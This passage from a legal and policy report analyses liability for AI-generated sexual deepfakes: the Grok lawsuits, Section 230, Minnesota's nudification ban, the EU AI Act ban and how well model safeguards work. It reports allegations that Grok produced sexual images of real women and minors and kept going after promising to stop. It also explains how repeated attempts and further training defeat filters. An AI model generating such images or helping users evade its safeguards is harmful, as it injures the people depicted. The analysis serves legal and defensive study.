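3. The model generated the nude body, which is what makes the picture unlawful.
4. The model is not a legal person, so the company that runs it is responsible for what it generates.
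5. The company is therefore at least partly a provider of the picture and is not immune.

The two arguments differ mainly on what made the picture unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, held that a website loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Under this test, the developer of a tool that translates a libel into French would probably keep its immunity, because the original was already libelous, but the developer of an image model would probably lose it, because the unlawful content did not exist until the model made it. The teenagers' lawyers seem to have written their complaint with this test in mind, since they stress that the uploaded photographs were lawful until Grok altered them.

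The argument for immunity is stronger when a user has worked hard to defeat a model's safeguards. Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and "the user deliberately circumvents them". But since the model still made the picture, that is mainly a reason to find the company not at fault rather than to grant it immunity.

Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it doesn't protect AI companies from liability for their chatbots' output. Collin Walke, an Oklahoma lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that he expected courts to extend the protection as far as possible. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to prevent this, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

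Courts have not yet followed Walke's prediction. The Daily Journal reported that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI. On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg in California issued the closest rulings, in two cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that although scammers had prompted the wording, it was "still the creation of Meta". He held that Meta was immune in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that scammers created.

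Grok's victims have a stronger argument than the *Bouck* plaintiffs. The scammers in *Bouck* gave Meta's tool a false promise to elaborate, whereas a woman's portrait contains nothing unlawful. But *Bouck* is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and Seeborg still dismissed the case in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, so a federal statute barred the plaintiffs' state-law claims. Grok's victims would not face that obstacle, but they would still have to prove every element of their claims.

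A victim can also try to avoid the issue by suing over a product's design instead of what it published. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a speed filter that had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. Congress also added an exception to Section 230 for some sex-trafficking claims through FOSTA. This helps explain why the teenagers accuse xAI of profiting from sex trafficking, although the term doesn't fit computer-generated pictures well.

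### The suits over Grok

| Case | Filed in 2026 | Main allegation | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Clair v. xAI | 15 January, New York | Grok is dangerously designed and a public nuisance | Judge ordered transfer to Texas, no result known from her challenge |
| Women's class action | 23 January, California | xAI left out standard safeguards | Continuing in California |
| Minors' class action | 16 March, California | xAI, and later Stability AI, made or enabled CSAM | Complaint amended in July, no decision on liability |
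| Abuse survivor's class action | Late August, California | xAI trained Grok on images of real abuse | No ruling known |
| xAI v. St. Clair | 15 January, Texas | She broke xAI's terms by suing in New York | No final ruling known |
| xAI v. Harwood | 14 July, Texas | He broke xAI's terms by making sexual images | No outcome known |

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that Grok made sexual images of her, some from a childhood photograph, and continued after promising to stop. Like the teenagers, she argues that Grok's output is "xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026) reports that the judge refused her request for an immediate order against the company but told xAI to explain why he shouldn't grant one later.

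On the day St. Clair sued, xAI sued her in Texas for $75,000. It argued that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute in Tarrant County, according to CNN. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying". The New York judge ordered her case moved to Texas. In July, six months after she sued, the judge refused to delay the transfer while she challenged it in a higher court, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

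The women in the class action have done better on these preliminary questions. In July a judge in San José let them keep their names secret, accepting that their fears of retaliation were reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On 28 September the court refused to pause the case or send it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The location matters because xAI's terms could force victims from all over the country to sue in courts the company chose. xAI's argument for enforcing those terms is weakest against a victim who never used Grok and so never accepted them.

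The minors' case tests whether a developer is liable when another company sells access to its model. The Tennessee teenagers learned that someone they knew had used a phone app to make sexual images of them and other girls, and had traded the images online. In March their lawyers alleged that the app used Grok through paid access. They argued that xAI's servers must have generated and sent out every image, because xAI has not released the model for others to run.

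On 7 July the lawyers added Stability AI to the complaint, now alleging that the app had relied on the company's tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The two allegations could both be true, since an app can use more than one model. But the change shows how hard it is for a victim to identify the developer, even with help from a police investigation.

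The distinction between the two companies matters legally because Stability AI never receives the request or holds the picture when people run a downloadable model on their own machines. A claim that it possessed or distributed CSAM therefore fits the facts poorly, and the teenagers' case against it depends more on design. They allege that Stability AI restricted sexual content in one version of its model, then relaxed the restriction when that version proved unpopular. If proven, this would be strong evidence that a safer design was feasible. Stability AI replied that it is "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety is not a top priority.

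The amended complaint also added two plaintiffs from other states. One alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images from a photograph taken when she was about 11. xAI reported him once to NCMEC, which receives such reports, but allegedly left out the generated images and his internet address, then ignored investigators' requests for the address. These allegations concern the company's own conduct after it suspected abuse, so it cannot answer them merely by pointing out that the user typed the prompts.

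**Training on abuse images.** In late August, a survivor of child sexual abuse filed another proposed class action, alleging that xAI trained Grok on pictures of her abuse and that Grok then generated new ones. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that she also accuses xAI of reusing Grok's abusive output as training data. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports that she wants the court to make xAI destroy all the CSAM it allegedly generated.

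This theory largely avoids the question of whether the user or the company made a picture, because the company trains its model before any user asks for anything. Section 230 is also less relevant, since the wrong would be xAI's own copying and use of the material. But the facts are harder to prove, because a model can produce an image that resembles a person without having been trained on pictures of her. The plaintiff will probably need access to xAI's training data and records of where it came from.

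### xAI's suits against users

xAI has made its case that users are to blame in court as well as in public. On 14 July it sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, then asked Grok to make them pornographic. The company says Grok refused some of his prompts.

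Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) described xAI's lawsuit as one of the first by an AI company against a user over explicit material. Reuters reported in October that xAI had "begun suing users", but no judgment against any of those users appears to be public.

xAI's claim against Harwood is for breach of contract, so it can win by showing that he agreed to its terms and broke them. The court need not decide whether he or xAI made the pictures, which means a win would do little to establish that users alone are responsible. It would also bring his alleged victims no compensation unless xAI chose to give them any money it won.

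The suit could help the people suing xAI. xAI itself says Harwood used Grok in this way for ten weeks, including five after X announced its restriction on editing pictures of real people. Lawyers for victims could ask why xAI did not close an account sooner after repeated refusals. xAI could answer that the refusals show it had safeguards, and that Harwood was determined to get past them.

### What the DEFIANCE Act would change

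Congress could settle some of these questions by passing the DEFIANCE Act. The Senate passed the bill again in January 2026, during the controversy over Grok, but the House does not appear to have voted on it. The bill would remove the doubt over whether the 2022 federal claim covers forgeries. A person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed or solicited it, or who knowingly produced or possessed it in order to disclose it, if the defendant knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented. Damages would start at $150,000.

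The bill plainly covers someone who orders and posts a picture. It would be harder to use against a developer, because the victim would have to prove the developer's knowledge, which is already the weak point in the CSAM claims. Minnesota's law gives victims a more direct claim against companies that provide tools for making such pictures, but a federal appeals court put it on hold in October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

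### One image, three defendants

Suppose a man pays an undressing app to alter a portrait of an adult colleague. The app adds its own instructions and sends the portrait to a general-purpose model that it rents from the developer. The developer's servers return a nude, and the man posts it. The table gives estimates of how well the colleague's claims would do under current American law.

| | The user | The app | The developer |
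|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate image statutes | Strong, where the statute covers fakes | Arguable, as it knew what it was selling | Weak, unless it knew what the app did |
| Defective design | None, as he supplied no product | Strong, if software is a product | Arguable, depending on its safeguards |
| Negligence | Unnecessary, as he acted deliberately | Strong | Arguable |
| Public nuisance | Weak | Arguable | Arguable |
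| Section 230 as a defence | Fails | Probably fails | Probably fails, but untested |
| Chance of collecting money | Low if he has few assets | Low if the operator is hidden or abroad | High, if she can identify the model |

If the portrait showed her as a minor, she would have a strong claim against the user under CSAM law, and her claims against the two companies would depend on what they knew.

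The woman's best claims are thus against the defendants least likely to pay. Suppose a California jury awards her $100,000 for lost earnings and therapy and $200,000 for distress, and assigns 60% of the fault to the user, 30% to the app and 10% to the developer for negligence. State law generally makes each defendant liable for all the financial losses but only for its own share of the distress. If the user and the app can't pay, the developer owes the full $100,000 plus 10% of the $200,000. That comes to $120,000, or 40% of the award, and the woman doesn't receive the other $180,000.

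## Banning the capability: Minnesota and the European Union

A victim who sues the developer of a general-purpose model usually has to prove that the company knew about the images or was at fault. Two laws passed in 2026 apply to developers more directly because they cover what a tool can produce as well as its intended use. Minnesota's House File 1606, in force from 1 August, prohibits companies from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts. The European Union's ban, which took effect on 2 December, applies to any AI system that can readily produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards. The two laws differ most in how they treat a developer that tried hard to prevent the images but occasionally failed.

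### What Minnesota forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, an act "prohibiting access to nudification technology", applies the same rule to undressing apps and chatbots that can edit photographs, because its definition of nudification does not depend on a tool's purpose. A tool nudifies a picture if it alters or generates one "to depict an intimate part not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable individual, and the result is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the body part belongs to that individual.

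Legislators took the definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault law, which lists the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genitals. That list makes sense for unwanted touching, but when applied to pictures it includes parts of the body that people show at a beach.

The law's only exception is for tools that require a human creator to apply substantial technological or artistic skill while directing the output, according to *Nudification technology*, a summary for the Minnesota House of Representatives (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). The ban therefore covers a company whose model generates a nude body from one sentence, but not someone who paints one by hand in Photoshop. There is no exception for consent, news, art or medicine, or for companies with good safeguards. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages.

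Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed the bill. Three women had told a House committee how a man they knew and trusted had used such technology on them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had made pictures and videos of more than 80 women, and that hers came from a family photograph on a private Facebook account. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to find and notify the others. Their experience supports acting against the tools, since none of them could have done anything before the images existed.

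### What the European Union forbids

The new Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act bans AI systems that make realistic sexual deepfakes without the subject's explicit consent, and point (bb) bans systems that make CSAM. A further paragraph limits both bans. A company may not put a system on the European market if either of these is true:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose;
- making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that the company observes or hears about.

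The first is a purpose ban, like those already aimed at undressing apps. The second covers general-purpose models, but only those with poor safeguards. The European Union's recitals, which explain the articles, add that companies remain free to develop the technical ability to generate images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden images, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. Examples in the recitals include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and handling complaints.

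A professional user breaks the ban only by using a system with the aim of making forbidden material, so generating a nude by accident is not an offence. A company may also sell a tool for making nudes of consenting adults if it can reliably collect and demonstrate their consent. Where national law allows it, developers may test whether a model can be made to produce CSAM, which they need to do to show that their safeguards work.

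| | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those whose website, app or software lets users nudify a picture | Those that put an AI system on the market or into service |
| Real person put in swimwear | Covered, according to the attorney general | Not covered |
| Subject consents | Still forbidden | Lawful |
| Good safeguards | No defence in the text | A defence, unless forbidden images are the system's purpose |
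| Maximum penalty | $500,000 per violation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Who enforces | Attorney general, and victims through lawsuits | The Commission's AI Office or national authorities |
| Early December 2026 | On hold during xAI's appeal | In force |

Unlike federal law and the European ban, Minnesota's law is broad enough to have covered most of the bikini pictures Grok generated in January, but that breadth is also its main legal weakness.

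### xAI's case against the Minnesota law

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Ellison's office set out and answered the company's arguments in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). xAI reasons as follows:

1. The pictures that people make with Grok Imagine, its image tool, are speech.
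2. The law applies or not depending on what a picture shows, so it restricts speech by content and must pass strict scrutiny.
3. Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of people who haven't consented, but the ban also covers pictures with no nudity, pictures whose subjects agreed, and pictures of political, medical or artistic value.
4. It penalises companies that forbid such images and enforce the rule, because the state need not prove that they knew or intended anything.
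5. Narrower laws already exist, including Minnesota's own deepfake statute and the federal Take It Down Act.

The third step is an overbreadth argument. Normally a company can challenge a law only for violating the company's own rights. Under the overbreadth doctrine, it can ask a court to strike down a whole law for violating other people's rights, but only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court stressed that this burden is heavy. If 95 of every 100 images that HF 1606 stops are CSAM or sexual deepfakes, and five are satire or pictures made with consent, a court would probably uphold the law and rule on the other five when somebody sues over them.

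Nobody has produced such a count. xAI does give figures on misuse in its complaint, stating that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent over 70,000 reports to NCMEC, and that police had made 244 arrests. xAI presents these numbers as proof that it enforces its rules, while Ellison's office cites them as proof that the rules aren't working and points out that the company offers no comparable figures for the lawful pictures it says the ban would stop. xAI's examples of harmless uses, such as colouring pages and restored family photographs, are plainly outside the law's scope.

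Minnesota's main reply is that the law does not restrict xAI's own speech. The state argues that the law regulates a product feature, much as a ban on lock picks regulates tools and not the reading of books in locked cases. It cites a federal appeals court that in 2026 treated computer code for 3D-printed guns as functional, not expressive. It adds that xAI cannot argue on its users' behalf, because the company's interests conflict with theirs when it bans nudification and has sued people over it.

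If judges accept that the law regulates conduct or is content-neutral, they will apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would then need to show only that the ban serves a substantial interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Whether the law qualifies for this lower standard will probably decide the case, and the state's position is vulnerable because a regulator can't tell whether a tool nudifies without looking at what its pictures show. Ellison also begins his own memorandum by describing the law as one that "bans AI-generated sexual images", which sounds like a rule about content.

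The strength of Minnesota's answers on overbreadth also depends on which test applies. The state accepts that the ban covers a woman who wants a fake nude of herself, but replies that she can take a real photograph instead. Similarly, it says that a satirist who wants to show a politician as a shirtless strongman can make the picture in Photoshop. Courts often uphold a content-neutral rule that leaves people other ways to say the same thing, but they are much less willing to accept that reply when the state has restricted speech because of its content.

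Ellison's office also argues that the ban exempts all satire, because the law covers only images that look real and nobody reasonably takes satire as fact. This confuses looking real with being taken as fact. A viewer might find the strongman's chest entirely convincing and still understand that the picture is a joke. The law would still cover the picture, because coverage depends only on whether the chest looks real.

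Minnesota openly defends the law's coverage of pictures without nudity. It argues that a competitive swimmer has chosen to appear in a brief swimsuit, whereas someone photographed fully dressed has not, and that the injury lies in taking that choice away. This is a serious argument about dignity, and it fits what happened to women on X in January. But covering these pictures extends the ban well beyond the images that courts have so far allowed states to punish. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's earlier law in *Casillas* partly because that law was narrow.

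**Narrower laws.** The state's answer is strongest on this point. Takedown and prosecution come after the image exists, and Ellison's office compares relying on them to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. It also cites *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, in which the Supreme Court recognised that suing a tool's distributor may be the only practical option when there are too many users to pursue. The low charging rates in England give this argument some factual support.

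The Trump administration's Justice Department backed xAI, arguing that Minnesota's law went much further than federal law and could stifle AI technology, according to *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). The first point is correct, since the federal Take It Down Act covers publication and removal but not the tools used to make the images. But a state law isn't unconstitutional merely because it goes further than federal law. Klasfeld adds that two free-speech groups without xAI's commercial interest, the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, also thought some of the wording went too far.

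### What the courts have decided

So far the judges have ruled only on whether Minnesota may enforce the law while the case continues. To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show that it will probably win, that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that an injunction is fair to the other side and in the public interest.

| Date in 2026 | Ruling | What it decided | What it left open |
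|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order | xAI's delay suggested that no harm was imminent | Whether to grant a longer injunction |
| 4 September | Frank refused a preliminary injunction | xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and the balance favoured the state | Whether the law is constitutional |
| 2 October | The Eighth Circuit granted an injunction during the appeal | The law is on hold for now | Why, and whether the law is constitutional |

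Frank based his September ruling largely on timing. Governor Tim Walz had signed the bill on 7 May, and xAI waited nearly three months to sue. Companies challenging another Minnesota law with the same start date, a ban on prediction markets, had sued early enough for a judge to rule before the ban took effect. xAI also seemed able to limit its losses, since it had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota.

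On the state's side, Frank cited CCDH's estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had posted. He found "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, MPR News reported. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, which tracks the court file. Headlines saying Musk had lost a free-speech fight therefore overstated the ruling.

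xAI appealed the same day. Four weeks later the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, granted the injunction in one sentence and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The likelihood of winning is one of the things judges normally consider before they grant such an order, so it hints that they took xAI's arguments seriously. It is a weak hint, because they may simply have wanted to keep things as they were while they studied the case.

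The order is still a little surprising because earlier in 2026 the same court let Minnesota keep enforcing a law against election deepfakes, and required challengers to show irreparable harm even when free speech is at stake. Fortune (2026) noted that judges had blocked much of a similar law in California. A guest on MPR News (2026) thought Minnesota's ban on fake nudes would be easier to defend than California's law, which restricted political speech. That seems right about the subject matter, but Minnesota's law, unlike California's, bans a tool even for people who consent to its use.

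The scope of the October order is also uncertain. Reuters reported, in a story carried by MPR News, that the court had put the law on hold. But xAI had originally asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI. If the appeals court granted no more than that, Ellison could still enforce the law against undressing apps. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of a later ruling, or of any penalty from the two months when the state was free to seek one.

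Minnesota could make its law much easier to defend by exempting images made with the subject's consent and no longer covering images of people in ordinary swimwear. The law would still cover companies that let users make nude images of women from photographs without their consent.

### The European ban's first days

No court has suspended the European ban, but its early effect was small. On the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still open to visitors in the European Union, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, whose terms were governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation ran the check for Green members of the European Parliament.

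One afternoon is too short to judge a ban. But the European Union had published the text on 24 July, so operators had more than four months' notice, and most of them evidently felt no need to act. The sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Indicator counted just over ten million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The two studies may have covered different sites and measured visits differently, so the figures don't prove that traffic almost quadrupled, but they show no decline.

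Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been the target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The Commission's first public step was to send Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they keep undressing tools from spreading.

The European Commission and national authorities share enforcement of the ban. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both the model and the system, and the Commission also handles AI systems embedded in very large platforms. Grok on X meets both descriptions. Most undressing apps fall to national authorities, some of which are very new. Ireland's AI Office, which has to deal with several of the largest technology companies, was five months old when the ban began.

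When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the recitals make the platform's risk assessments under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for examining the system. The Commission can still investigate directly under the AI Act, but officials looking at Grok will probably start with the risk reports that Vergnolle criticised for not mentioning it.

The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small or medium-sized company it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky explains. This rule protects start-ups from ruin, but it also protects undressing apps. The 2025 revenue estimate for 85 sites implies an average of no more than about $424,000 a year per site, and 7% of that is roughly $30,000, or less than four weeks' sales. A large developer with poor filters could be fined hundreds of millions, while a business devoted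 to making sexual deepfakes can treat the penalty as an expense. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which would hurt the operator more if it had anything in Europe for them to seize or block.

The regulation gives no failure rate, standard test or minimum set of measures for judging whether safeguards are adequate. "State of the art" in effect means what the best companies already do, so the requirement will rise as filters improve, but it would stay low if the whole industry were careless. Safeguards must also "sufficiently reduce" the risk, but the regulator decides what is sufficient, so developers have little way of knowing in advance whether theirs will qualify. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, more than a month after companies had to comply.

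The vagueness has a purpose, since a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date and companies could follow it while users found a way around it. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament who steered the changes through, said that companies "must build safeguards into their systems", according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. Until the guidelines or a first decision show how good those safeguards have to be, cautious developers will probably block too much, and careless ones will be able to argue that weak safeguards are enough.

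### A developer with one failure in a million

Suppose a general-purpose image editor has good filters, and that one request in a million, counting requests of every kind, ends in a sexual deepfake. People in Minnesota send it 100,000 requests a day. If failures are independent, then after *n* requests:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

The chance of at least one failure is 63% after ten days, or a million requests, and 95% after 30 days. Over a year, the developer should expect 36 or 37 failures.

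Under the plain wording of Minnesota's law, each of these images is a violation, and the maximum penalties would total about $18 million a year. Ellison's office did not deny xAI's claim that the law requires no proof of fault. It replied that xAI knows how much misuse occurs and has failed to stop it. That may be a fair answer about xAI, but it doesn't help this developer. A court could read a fault requirement into the law by holding that a company does not allow what it has tried hard to block. An attorney general might also decline to sue over a rare mistake, but a company can't safely rely on that.

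In the European Union, the same developer is probably within the law, because sexual deepfakes are not its purpose and a failure that nobody can repeat is hardly a "reproducible outcome". Once someone reports a failure, however, the developer must correct the problem.

| What happened | Minnesota | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A stray failure that nobody can repeat | Violation | Probably lawful |
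| A request that works every time, which nobody has reported | Violation for each image | Depends on whether good testing would have found it |
| The same request, reported and left unfixed | Violation for each image | Probably a violation |

A rate of one sexual deepfake per million requests can also hide a weak filter, because most people ask an image editor for harmless things. If only one request in 10,000 seeks a sexual deepfake, the filter lets through one such attempt in 100, and someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A European regulator should therefore ask developers how often deliberate attempts succeed, though developers would prefer to quote the rate for all their traffic.

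Minnesota imposes strict liability, meaning that a company is liable for the result however careful it was, while the European Union's ban judges the company's safeguards. Strict liability is simpler to enforce, because the state needs the picture and proof of which tool made it, while a European regulator has to evaluate a company's engineering. It also gives developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards after they have matched their competitors. A European developer whose safeguards have reached the state of the art gains nothing under the ban by improving them further.

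The drawback is the size of the penalty. If a developer's filters fail once in a million requests, a maximum penalty of $500,000 per failure raises the expected cost of every request, lawful or not, by up to 50 cents. Undressing apps charge 10 to 50 cents for a picture, and general-purpose chatbots often charge nothing for an ordinary edit. A developer facing that cost would do better to block users in Minnesota from editing pictures of people than to spend more on its filters, and users who wanted to repair an old family portrait would lose the tool too. If the failure rate fell to one in 100 million, the added cost would be at most half a cent, and the developer might keep the feature.

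A smaller penalty would keep much of the benefit. If the company owed the person shown $20,000 for each image, the expected cost would be two cents a request. Most developers could afford that, and the victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Under the European ban, a woman has no claim against the developer if good filters miss a deepfake of her. She must rely on national law or pursue the man who typed the request.

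## What safeguards can prevent, and what downloadable models escape

Under the European ban, a developer's liability for sexual deepfakes depends largely on how good its safeguards are. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can intervene at six points, from choosing the training data to suspending a user. A company that lets people download the model gives up four of them, and further training can undo the other two.

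### Six places to intervene

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Main weakness | Once someone has downloaded the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Leaves out nudity, children or both | Filters miss pictures, and the model loses lawful abilities | Further training can undo it |
| Removing a concept | Alters the finished model so that it no longer produces nudity | The ability often survives in a hidden form | Further training can undo it |
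| Refusing prompts | Checks the words of each request | Innocent words can have a sexual aim | The user can leave it out |
| Checking uploads | Looks for known abuse images and for children | No picture shows whether its subject consented | The user can leave it out |
| Scanning finished images | Classifies each picture before the user sees it | It makes errors in both directions | The user can leave it out |
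| Acting against accounts | Suspends or reports users | Users can open new accounts | There is no account |

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's portrait to a general-purpose image editor and asks for a nude. Before releasing the model, the developer could have kept nude pictures out of the training data, leaving the model with little to invent a body from. DeepNude, for example, could not make nude men because it had not been trained on pictures of them. The developer could also have trained the finished model to produce clothed people when asked for nudity. This costs far less than retraining from scratch, but it tends to hide the ability rather than remove it. Minh Pham and other researchers at New York University tested several such methods in 2023 and found that none completely removed the concept it targeted.

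When the request arrives, one program can check its wording and another can examine the portrait. A word filter would stop the blunt requests that Grok granted in January but could miss subtler ones. An image check can show that the portrait matches a known abuse image or that the person looks like a child, but not whether the colleague consented. The developer therefore has to verify consent or refuse to undress anyone in a real photograph. Refusing is much simpler, and xAI eventually promised to do so for Grok's account on X.

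When the developer scans the finished picture, the user's wording no longer matters. The developer also knows what the user uploaded, so it can treat a nude based on a real person's portrait differently from a nude of no particular person. It can suspend the user's account and, if the person shown is a child, report the user to the authorities.

Large developers publish little about how often these checks fail. xAI's figures on suspended accounts, for example, don't show how many forbidden images got through. The most thorough recent measurement concerns the training data.

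### What filtering the training data achieves

The best-known failure to filter involved LAION-5B, the collection Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries he suspected were CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German non-profit behind the collection, withdrew it and released a cleaned version the following August with 2,236 links removed. Models trained on the old version stayed in circulation. Researchers have also found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or CSAM in other widely used collections, including ImageNet and LAION-400M, according to Ding and colleagues.

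The suspected entries were only about one in 1.8 million of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion. Removing them was right for the sake of the children shown, but probably did little to limit what a model could make. An image model can combine things it has only seen separately, such as an astronaut and a horse. A model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine those too.

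Child-safety groups, including the American non-profit Thorn, therefore advise developers to keep children out of any training data that contains adult sexual material. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such advice, and tests whether removing children from the data works.

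They first tried more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in collections of captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the pictures that showed children, so in a collection with 100 million such pictures, it would miss six million.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They could not ethically or legally try to make CSAM, so they substituted pictures of a child wearing glasses, which also combine two separate things, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made such a picture harder to get, but at most 12 attempts were enough to produce one with high probability. If "high" means 95%, about one attempt in five succeeded. The children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Filtering also damaged lawful uses. The filtered models were worse at drawing playgrounds and less likely to show a young woman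 when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

Glasses are an imperfect stand-in for sexual content because pictures of people wearing them are common in ordinary data. A developer that removed sexual material as well as children would presumably do better, but filtering out sexual material is not fully reliable either. Stability AI trained version 2 of Stable Diffusion without the pictures that LAION-5B's labels rated most likely to be sexual, and Creţu and colleagues cite later work showing that the model could still produce explicit images.

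More drastic filtering does work. Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI removed all pictures of people from their model's training data, and then could not get the model to draw anyone. But a company could not sell such a model as a tool for editing family photographs.

### Ten million edits a day

The checks that run while people use a model make two kinds of error. They let some forbidden images through, and they block some lawful ones. Suppose an editor receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1% would produce a forbidden image. That makes 10,000 forbidden edits and 9,990,000 lawful ones. If a filter catches 99% of the forbidden edits and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones, then each day:

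forbidden images that get through = 10,000 × 1% = 100

lawful edits blocked = 9,990,000 × 1% = 99,900

The filter blocks 109,800 edits, 91% of which are lawful. It blocks only 1% of lawful edits, but lawful edits outnumber forbidden ones 999 to 1.

Most filters give each picture a score and block those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A stricter threshold also blocks pictures with lower scores. The rates below are invented, but real filters show the same pattern.

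| Threshold | Forbidden edits caught | Lawful edits wrongly blocked | Forbidden images that get through | Lawful edits blocked | Share of blocked edits that were forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 0.1% | 500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 100 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 10 | 499,500 | 2% |

Each step prevents fewer forbidden images than the last and blocks more lawful edits. Moving from the loose threshold to the middle one stops 400 more forbidden images and blocks 89,910 more lawful edits, or about 225 per image. Moving to the strict threshold stops another 90 images and blocks 4,440 more lawful edits for each one.

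Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the filter is blocking. Most people would give up thousands of holiday photos to prevent one abuse image of a real child. But wrongful blocks disproportionately affect people whose lawful pictures resemble forbidden ones, such as swimming coaches, painters and breast-cancer charities. The editor may refuse much of what they ask for, even though the average rate of wrongful blocks is 1%.

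A developer can partly avoid this trade-off by combining different checks. If a word filter catches 90% of forbidden requests and an image scanner catches 90% of the rest, only 100 of the 10,000 get through, although neither check is very good alone. This assumes that the two fail independently. If the requests that get past the word filter are also unusually hard for the scanner, and it catches only half of them, 500 get through.

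Suspending accounts helps because determined users try repeatedly. If a filter misses one forbidden request in 100, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after the third refusal cuts that chance to 3%.

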